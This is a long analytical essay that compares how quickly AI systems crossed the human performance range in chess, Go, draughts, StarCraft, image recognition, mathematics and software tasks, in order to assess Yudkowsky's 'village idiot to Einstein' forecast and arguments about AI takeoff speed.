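Chess has the best records, because players have Elo ratings, which predict the results of games between them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the top of the range at the highest human rating. It dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a machine at about 800. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 by about 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date, which made the range look narrower. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten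 Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Informed guesses, including some by the developer of a successful Go program, suggest that they played better than beginners by 1987. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the date for the top of the range. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. In October DeepMind revealed a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half.

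AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. Part of the evidence that the program had reached beginner level is that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after the company showed it to shareholders. The paper dates the end to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title after he withdrew with cancer. Chinook was close to the best human player but not clearly better.

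Korzekwa (2020) estimated when programs crossed the human range in StarCraft, a strategy video game released in 1998. People who write StarCraft programs told him that a program could probably have beaten a new player from the game's release. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th on that year's professional circuit. This put AlphaStar at a high professional level but not a superhuman one, and its level depends partly on how fast it is allowed to issue commands. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end of the crossing come from different games.

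ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the usual test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the bottom of the human range on five untrained people, whose error rates ran from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19. It bases the top on one annotator who practised first and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. The neural network AlexNet passed the bottom of the range in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another network passed the top in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

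The table also includes diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye.

| Task | Before the human range | Crossing the human range | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years |
| Go | Under 19 years, from 1968 | Over 30 years (to 2017) | At least 3 years |
| Draughts | About 5 years, from 1951 | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, to perfect play |
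| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 20 years (1998–2018), to high professional level | Not known |
| ImageNet | At least 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015), from untrained to trained | At least 5 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Not known | 20 years (1996–2016), from just below expert level | Not known |

Most of the figures for further progress stop in 2020, when AI Impacts did the research. "Perfect play" in draughts refers to a 2007 result showing how either side can guarantee a draw from the opening position. Draughts programs could still get better at beating people who make mistakes.

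### The width of the human range in chess

Chess ratings allow a comparison of distances as well as years. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In the Elo rating system for chess, every 400-point difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. In an online debate about the width of the human range, one participant put a median chess player at about 1,000, the Norwegian champion Magnus Carlsen at 2,850 and the program Stockfish 15 at about 3,620. By these estimates, Carlsen is 1,850 points above the median player, and Stockfish is 770 points above Carlsen.

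For a lead of 770 Elo points, 10^(770/400) is about 84, so the expected score *E* is 84/85, or 98.8 percent. Stockfish would score about 84 points for each one of Carlsen's. The participant took a lead of about 600 Elo points to mean that the program was 13 times better, but the formula gives a ratio of about 32 for that lead.

By the same formula, Carlsen would score about 42,000 points for each point the median player scored. The human gap is therefore 500 times the machine's lead as a ratio, but only 2.4 times as large in rating points. Rating points suit a line like Yudkowsky's better, because distances on a line have to add up. Two gaps of 400 rating points add up to 800, while the tenfold score ratios they correspond to multiply to a hundredfold ratio.

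These figures are rough, because Elo ratings are only comparable among players in the same pool, and the strongest programs mostly play one another. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) rates Stockfish 15 at 3574, while Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2023) rates it at 3700. Those ratings would put Stockfish's lead over Carlsen at 724 or 850 points, and the ratio of their scores at 65 or 133. The "median player" is also the median only among people who play chess, and most people don't.

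Chess programs gained roughly 43 points a year by these ratings, from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. They then gained about 47 a year until July 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list stood at 3558. Their pace above the human range was nearly the same as their pace within it. That fits Walsh's view that the human level isn't special, and it supports the weaker form of the fifth premise, that human ability is not an upper limit. It doesn't test the stronger form, because chess programs don't write better chess programs.

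The mismatch between pools also affects the 2006 date, which comes from comparing a computer's rating on one list with a person's on another. But at this pace, an error of 100 points would move the date by only about two years. Progress has also continued since 2020. Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 points for version 17, up to 46 for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19, each over the previous version.

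A chess program that improves by 43 rating points a year gains less than four points a month. It could cross the human range in a month, as Yudkowsky's AI arrow does, only if that range were less than four points wide. With a gap that small, the stronger player scores 50.5 percent.

### Why the image results are harder to read

ImageNet has by far the shortest crossing in the table, partly because its range is narrow. The three years cover only the distance from casual volunteers to one practised annotator. Few people label photographs for fun, so nobody knows how well a gifted person would do after years of practice. The closest equivalent in chess might be the range from a beginner rated 800 to an average player rated 1500, which programs would have taken about 16 years to cross at their average pace. So the narrow range explains some of the difference from chess, but probably not all of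 it.

A new method also helped. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the 2010, 2011 and 2012 contests mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, except AlexNet's in 2012. AI Impacts nevertheless found that this jump was worth no more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though it had only two years of contests from which to estimate that rate. The choice of volunteers matters less. The least accurate of the five got 26 percent wrong, and starting from that level would lengthen the crossing by at most two years.

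Passing the test also did not mean machines saw as well as people. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still beat object-recognition models in real-world use, even though the models did well on existing test sets, including some designed to be hard for machines. One reason was that nobody had measured how difficult the test images were. If most were easy, a model could score well without being good at recognizing the hard ones.

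Detecting diabetic retinopathy raises similar problems. Doctors judge a test for it by its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* takes the average of 14 ophthalmologists as expert level.

| Year | Who made the diagnosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
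|---|---|---|---|
| – | Average ophthalmologist | 82% | 95% |
| 1996 | First algorithm | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| 2007 | Later algorithm | 86% | 77% |
| 2013 | Later algorithm | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | Google's algorithm | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The wait from 1996 to 2016 was twenty years, not the ten or so that Johnson describes. The systems of 2007 and 2013 raised more false alarms than the first one, but they were tested on different images, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Google's system was on a par with eight ophthalmologists in its own study, but its specificity at the setting shown was slightly lower than the average expert's. Whether it was superhuman depends on how many more false alarms one would accept to catch another case.

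Not all later systems have done so well. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivities ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most did no better than human graders. A machine that outperforms experts on one set of images can evidently score within the human range on another.

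### Talent and training

In a comment on Grace's 2015 article, a reader raises a more basic objection, similar to Barnett's, that skill at chess reflects both general intelligence and training. The reader imagines a neural network trained to predict text and then given extra training in British history. Its answers about history improve a great deal, perhaps by as much as AI as a whole improved over twenty years. Those twenty years would be weak evidence of how far apart two general models are. Similarly, a wide range of skill at chess need not mean a wide range of general intelligence. The reader adds that people may choose competitive games because practice makes such a difference in them.

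Giving everyone the same training would separate talent from practice. A participant in the online debate about chess ratings cited a 1960s psychology experiment in which animals and people learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best group of people needed 138. The gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550 trials) is about as large as the gap between the children and the best group (622). One simple task can't establish how wide the human range is, especially when young children stand in for the least able people.

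The objection rules out using chess to measure the range of general intelligence, but it is a weaker defense of the forecast that machines would cross that range quickly. Even if practice accounted for three quarters of the 2,050 points between a beginner at 800 and Carlsen, chess programs gaining 43 points a year would have needed about twelve years to cross the remaining quarter.

### Which tasks have a record

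As Alexander's commenter noted, people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so they seldom write histories of fast crossings. Grace knew of some fast crossings but thought the clearest were on easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. Leaving out fast crossings makes crossings look slower than they usually are. Leaving out tasks on which machines are still within the human range, because they have no end date yet, has the opposite effect.

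The time machines took to cross the human range can't be measured for some tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers have tested some programs only against experts, so the date when machines passed beginners is unknown. *Superhuman isn't well specified* says that "superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess but not for skills like persuasion or the soft skills an office job requires.

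Six tasks, three of them board games, can't establish a typical crossing time, but they can refute a general rule that machines cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Chess, Go and draughts players have brains as alike as anyone's, yet in each game programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest. The fourth premise therefore needs some further reason to expect a general AI to be different.

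Grace suggested one. She estimated that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles, while human brains might gain about 300 for each doubling in size. The second figure comes from a chain of rough steps:

- The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 percent, so doubling a brain's size is a change of about 7 standard deviations.
- Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so 7 standard deviations of size would bring about 2 of intelligence.
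- If about half of that carried over to chess, it would bring one standard deviation of chess skill, or about 300 points.

At 300 points per doubling, a system would need about 7 doublings to cover the 2,050 points from beginner to Carlsen. At the chess programs' rate, it would need 34 to 68. An AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the range much faster. Grace called the correlations behind this "problematic but nevertheless suggestive". The weakest step is probably using small differences between people to predict the effect of doubling a brain's size.

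### AlphaGo's last stretch

Go gives the best evidence that a slow crossing can end quickly. In January 2015 Grace wrote that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close. That October, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and nineteen months later it beat Ke Jie. Five months after that, DeepMind revealed the version that won 89 games out of 100 against its predecessor. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 363 points, which would have taken chess programs around eight years at their usual pace. (Games between two versions of one program may exaggerate the improvement against other opponents.)

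The last version also learned Go only by playing itself, starting with random moves. In about forty days of training, it went from worse than any beginner to better than Ke Jie. Those forty days don't include the decades of work on Go programs, neural networks and faster chips that DeepMind needed before it could begin the training. For most of those decades, Go programs could already beat some human players.

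The fourth premise is about the thirty years in which people had Go programs of roughly human ability but no superhuman ones. But a professional who ignored Go programs until one could beat a professional on even terms had less than two years' warning before one beat the best player in the world. The forty days show how quickly a single system can improve once somebody has found the right method.

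## How fast language models have moved through the human range

In the summer of 2025, a user of X wrote that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but said that crossing it had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He argued that language models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in May and September 2024. He added that his peers had seldom offered a clear bet against his views, but had done so on this question, and that he had won.

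Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, which is about the time between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and the summer of 2025. He was therefore probably allowing for the earliest model that anyone might call a village idiot. Five years is much shorter than the 49 years that chess programs took, but about sixty times as long as the month in his 2008 image of the AI arrow.

The percentage is a weak defence, because any five-year stretch is less than 7 percent of 75 years. It also covers only the time that models had spent in the human range so far, since Yudkowsky did not claim that any language model had reached Einstein's level by 2025. Two years earlier, he had already said in an interview that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He thought his mistake was to imagine machines with all the human abilities and overlook the stage when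 they would have only some.

### Time or headroom

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started an online discussion of the concession. He had long considered the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious mistake that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made about AI. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant. Scholl took the 2008 essay to mean that we can learn little from the differences among familiar minds about how intelligent a mind could be, and he asked whether anything recent had changed that. Shlegeris admitted that he had been sloppy, but Yudkowsky told him he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky was conceding a mistake about how long machines would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be.

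Scholl was right about the essay, since it gives no dates. But the month does appear in the book chapter from the same year, so Shlegeris was right about Yudkowsky's forecasts.

That month is a separate claim from Yudkowsky's statement, in his debate with Hanson, that he expected a fast, local takeoff on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", though people often confuse the two. In the debate he was describing a single AI pulling far ahead of everything else and quickly producing technology that would take people decades, not how long machines will spend between the village idiot and Einstein before the takeoff starts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* objected that somebody who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. The commenter added that people might have years or decades of warning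 if an AI had to be clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook before it took off.

A participant in the 2025 discussion who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute remembered a stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. That claim is hard to reconcile with five years of roughly human-level machines. Another participant said the curve would still be close to vertical even if crossing the gap took ten more years, two theoretical breakthroughs and another collapse in AI funding. The two could agree on every date and still disagree about whether progress was fast, because ten years is very short on a chart of evolution but long enough for a government to pass laws.

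### The bet on the mathematics olympiad

The bet Yudkowsky said he had won was presumably the one with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. They bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent.

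Christiano proposed to settle the bet in bits of credit, which measure how much more probability the winner gave to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Both men thought a gold was unlikely, and Yudkowsky was only less surprised by it than Christiano.

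The win is weak evidence about the distance from village idiot to Einstein. Christiano wrote in advance that the result would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, since few people had invested in machines that prove theorems. But he also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

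On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade the proofs, and they had to agree on every score. Google's Gemini Deep Think also solved five problems, and the olympiad's own coordinators graded its work.

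In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes described the deadline as the end of 2025 and sometimes said the AI had to be built before the contest. He preferred the second version because it was more precise. According to a comment under his original post, the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and Christiano confirmed it.

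Commenters on *openai claims imo gold medal*, a discussion of the announcement, thought the contest had been easy that year. By one set of difficulty ratings, it was the first in twenty years with five problems rated 25 or lower. An older Google model could sometimes solve the third problem. Harder problems might have delayed the medal, though Google had already reached silver standard in July 2024.

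### From schoolchild to gold medallist

School word problems are a better test of when machines passed an ordinary person than olympiad problems, on which most adults would score close to zero. In October 2021, OpenAI reported that its best system scored 55 percent on a set of school word problems, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. Machines went from slightly below a child's level to olympiad gold in 45 months. Under the olympiad's rules, roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold, and the contestants are the best young mathematicians in their countries.

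Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the medal, compared such tests by how long they take the best humans. He put school word problems at about 0.1 minutes each and olympiad problems at about 100. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, over 45 months, which averages one doubling every four and a half months. The progress surprised Wei, who had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 models would score 30 percent on MATH, a test he put at about one minute a problem.

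A gold medallist is still a long way from Einstein, who worked on problems that nobody had solved. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

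A blogger's report is weak evidence for such a large claim, and it leaves unclear how much of the work was Alpoge's. But other mathematicians can run a Lean proof through the checker, so they should soon find any mistake unless it lies in how the theorem was stated. If the proof holds, it would be reasonable to say that machines crossed most or all of the human range in mathematics in about five years, from late 2021 to late 2026. Alexander's invented scale B also put the whole crossing at about five years.

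### Software tasks of increasing length

The best-known measure of progress outside mathematics comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

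| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

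The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information.

The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, a 274-fold increase, or about eight doublings. It doubled every 4.4 months on average, close to the pace in mathematics. Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest doubling time.

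The most recent values are much less certain than the early ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests included few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which is why the entry for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

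Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra would be at the upper end of what she had expected in January, although METR has changed its set of tasks since then.

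A time horizon doesn't show where a model falls between the village idiot and Einstein. METR compares models with people who have the relevant skills, and most adults couldn't do a programming task that takes a skilled person 3.5 minutes. GPT-4 was therefore already well inside the human range on this measure, and later models can finish longer expert tasks.

Task length can still give a rough idea of how far models have to go. Einstein spent about eight years, or some 400 working weeks, developing general relativity. Going from one-week tasks to 400-week tasks takes 8.6 doublings. At 3.6 to 4.4 months per doubling, that would take between two and a half and just over three years. A model could then complete, about half the time, a task that takes a skilled person eight years. This would be weak evidence that the model could have found general relativity, because many eight-year projects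 don't require anything like Einstein's insight.

### Tasks without an answer key

Insight is harder to test than programming because nobody can write an automatic check for a good idea. METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include some tests of insight. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

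These failures show that models had not reached expert level on this work when they could already finish a week of expert programming. They do not place the models below the village idiot, who would also struggle to design a test that impressed METR. The models were better at programming partly because of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at a task), which works best where a computer can check whether the model succeeded.

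Even within AI research, tasks at a company seem to be harder than test tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that AI agents completed without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the overstatement is growing. He points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' extrapolations implied.

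One can do a rough check with OpenAI's percentages by placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve commonly used for success rates, through the two points for each month. This gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon on OpenAI's own work was about one-eighteenth of the reported working week, but the horizon was doubling every five months, nearly as fast as METR's.

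The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely changed. These figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the table, but they support Naam's criticism. It is strongest for work where a failure does serious harm and people need a model to succeed nearly every time. For work where someone can check the results and discard the failures, the models were about a year and a half behind METR's chart and improving at a similar rate.

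Newer models do not improve evenly. In early December 2026, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* and thought it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

The fastest recorded rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract computer games that measures how efficiently a player learns something new. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

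According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra's score rose to 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96 percent of levels and took about half as many actions as people. Rival developers could not use that harness, so 62.7 percent is the fairer figure for comparing models. The foundation said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

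Models went from almost nothing to roughly human performance in six months, but that is not the same as crossing the human range. The published scores compare models with a single human standard and don't show how far apart weak and strong human players are. The designers also partly determined the starting date, because they wanted games that people could solve and existing models could not. Machines will always start near the bottom of such a test, even if they have been improving for decades.

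### Choosing the starting date

Any overall verdict depends on when language models reached the village idiot's level. In 2023, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay treated GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, as roughly a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, from March 2023, as somewhat above the village idiot. The reader reasoned that if the distance from village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from chimpanzee to village idiot, an Einstein-level model should follow within about a year. The reader thought this very unlikely.

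Alexander's two scales allow a more exact calculation, since both put 30 points between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. If machines took *t* years to cover those 30 points and continued at the same pace, they would cross the human range in *t*/3 years on scale B, where it spans 10 points, and in 14*t*/3 years on scale A, where it spans 140. The table starts from GPT-2 and lists three candidates for the village idiot. It includes o1 because that was OpenAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering.

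| Village idiot | Time since GPT-2 (*t*) | Einstein on scale B (narrow range) | Einstein on scale A (wide range) | Time in human range by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1.3 years | Late 2020 | Mid-2026 | 6.5 years |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.1 years | Mid-2024 | 2042 | 3.7 years |
| o1 (September 2024) | 5.6 years | Mid-2026 | 2050 | 2.2 years |

If GPT-4 was the village idiot, the prediction of a narrow range was wrong, because no language model was close to Einstein in the middle of 2024. The best mathematical system had just reached silver-medal standard in a competition for school students. If o1 was the village idiot, a narrow range predicts an Einstein in the middle of 2026. That date looks about right for mathematics if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, but too early for research that depends on judgment.

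In the table, a wide human range that began with GPT-3 and a narrow one that began with o1 both end with machines reaching Einstein's level in mid-2026. Agreeing on that date would therefore not settle how wide the range is. People would also have to agree on when machines reached the village idiot's level.

People disagree about whether GPT-4 was smarter than a village idiot. In the 2023 discussion, one participant couldn't imagine anyone talking to both and concluding that the village idiot was cleverer. Another replied that GPT-4 was far worse at most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, such as making long-term plans and moving around in a complicated world. Yudkowsky's choice of GPT-4o or o1 has some support, since the models available before late 2024 were poor at reasoning, but it is also the choice that makes his old forecast look best.

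Some participants in Shlegeris's discussion would date AI's entry into the human range even later. One doubted that AI could yet do most jobs in full, without help, as well as the worst professionals, even where it was better at most of the separate tasks, though he made exceptions for therapy and tutoring. On this view, models have not reached the bottom of the human range, so nobody can yet say how fast they will cross it. The forecast of a month would then not be refuted, but Yudkowsky himself did not use this defence.

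### Hours, years and decades

Even by the shortest interval in the table, language models have already taken 2.2 years to move through the human range, and they are still short of expert level on some tasks. This rules out a crossing in hours, weeks or a month, whichever starting date is used. No single release has come close to covering the distance either. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from 5.3 to about 12 hours, a little over one doubling. The increase from GPT-4 to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was more than nine doublings.

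In competition mathematics, machines went from below a child's level to a gold medal in less than four years. That counts against using chess, where the crossing took decades, as a guide to language models. One suggested reason for the faster crossing is that language models learned from human writing and so began with much of what people already knew. The crossing could still take decades for tasks that need judgment, because less than seven years have passed since GPT-3. Progress may be speeding up, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with the research.

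The evidence best fits a crossing of the human range that takes years. It takes about four years in competition mathematics, perhaps five to reach the frontier of mathematics, and an unknown number for work that can't be checked automatically. Chalmers allowed decades for AI to go from the level of an average human to beyond the best, so all of this is compatible with his view.

The Hanson debate's separate forecast of a takeoff in "weeks or hours" concerns an AI that can already improve itself without much human help, so the record so far does not test it. Scholl made a similar point about Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Neither doubling has happened, so Yudkowsky and Christiano's main disagreement is still open. But the 2008 chapter also predicted that people would still be calling machines dumb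 a month before the machines surpassed everyone. People have now had more than two years to notice that machines are not dumb, counting from the starting date Yudkowsky himself chose.

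## Why critics say language models do not belong on the animal-to-genius scale

Asking how fast a machine crosses the human range assumes that it belongs on the same scale as the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky drew that scale for brains, and a language model is not a simulated brain. Several critics therefore think the record of language models reveals little about how far apart the village idiot and Einstein should be. Their objections start from how developers make these models.

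### From random numbers to a reasoning model

AI companies keep most details of their training secret, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of a whole family of models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. These start out random, and training changes them in stages:

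1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from web pages and academic papers.
2. It then learns to predict a much smaller selection of text, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, followed by some very long documents.
3. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers that include long written-out reasoning, and to favour the better of two answers.
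4. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and a program rewards the answers that pass a check.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log₂ *p* bits. The penalty is 0.15 bits for a probability of 90 percent, 1 bit for 50 percent, and 6.6 bits for 1 percent. After each batch of text, software adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

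Reinforcement learning needs no text to copy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical small run, in which the model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every step. A checker scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and the software compares each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The software then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Over 200 steps, the model writes about 1.6 million answers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build Olmo 3, writing the answers takes more time and energy than learning from them.

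Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the research that produced the training method. The 2026 estimate was that just running a human brain emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the same chips.

None of these stages involves scanning a brain or copying a neuron. The essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* points out that a transformer has only a handful of kinds of component, while the brain has thousands of types of neuron. Training doesn't pass through animal stages either, since even a half-trained language model writes text, though poorly, which a mouse can't do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) emphasises that writing is only about five thousand years old and that every child has to be taught it, whereas speech comes without instruction. A language model learns from this recent human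 invention and skips the abilities that evolved before it. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) adds that children learn by constantly interacting with other speakers, and that a model's knowledge doesn't rest on senses or movement. It concludes that language models are, for now, a poor model of how people use language.

The second premise of the brain-simulation argument, that simulations climb through animal levels of intelligence, therefore doesn't apply to language models. The third premise, that human brains are nearly alike, may still be true, but it doesn't indicate how much more training a transformer needs to go from one person's level to another's.

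### A ceiling at the level of the data

One participant in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's concession argued that the slow crossing came from the way language models learn. Developers can download enough text from the internet to train a model to imitate an ordinary person, but nobody has a comparable amount of text by geniuses. Models would therefore improve quickly until they reached the ordinary human level and more slowly after that, even if the village idiot and Einstein had almost the same brain.

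*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* develops this argument. The internet contains a little text by people with IQs as high as about 160, and none by anyone above 200. About one person in 32,000 scores above 160 on the usual scale, so if everybody wrote the same amount, those people would account for about 170 million of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens. They probably write more than their share, but even several times that amount would be far too little to train a capable model by current methods.

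A larger model trained on the same text would simulate an ordinary person more exactly, perhaps better than any novelist or actor could, but that person would still be ordinary. The essay allows that a model could write in one pass what took a group of people many drafts, such as a Wikipedia article, and that developers might extrapolate from the cleverest writers to an IQ of perhaps 240. To go further, they would need machines of that level to write a new internet to train on. If a mind 2.4 times as capable needs a model 2.4 times as large and proportionally more training data, the machines must write 2.4 times as much text at 2.4 times the cost per word. That is about 5.8 times the cost of having machines write the original internet, and each further round costs more.

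The weak point of this calculation is the figure of 2.4. IQ scores only rank people against one another, so an IQ of 150 doesn't mean someone is one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. The true multiple could be much larger or smaller. The essay's broader point, that the best examples are rare and machines would have to spend resources to produce better ones, doesn't depend on this figure.

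David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, calculates that language models can be no more creative than an average person, because a system built on probabilities must eventually choose between novelty and making sense (Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*). This limit can't hold in mathematics, where language models have written proofs good enough for a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the average person could not do. It may be closer to true for fiction or design, where no program can separate good strange ideas from nonsense.

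### Can a predictor surpass the people it predicts?

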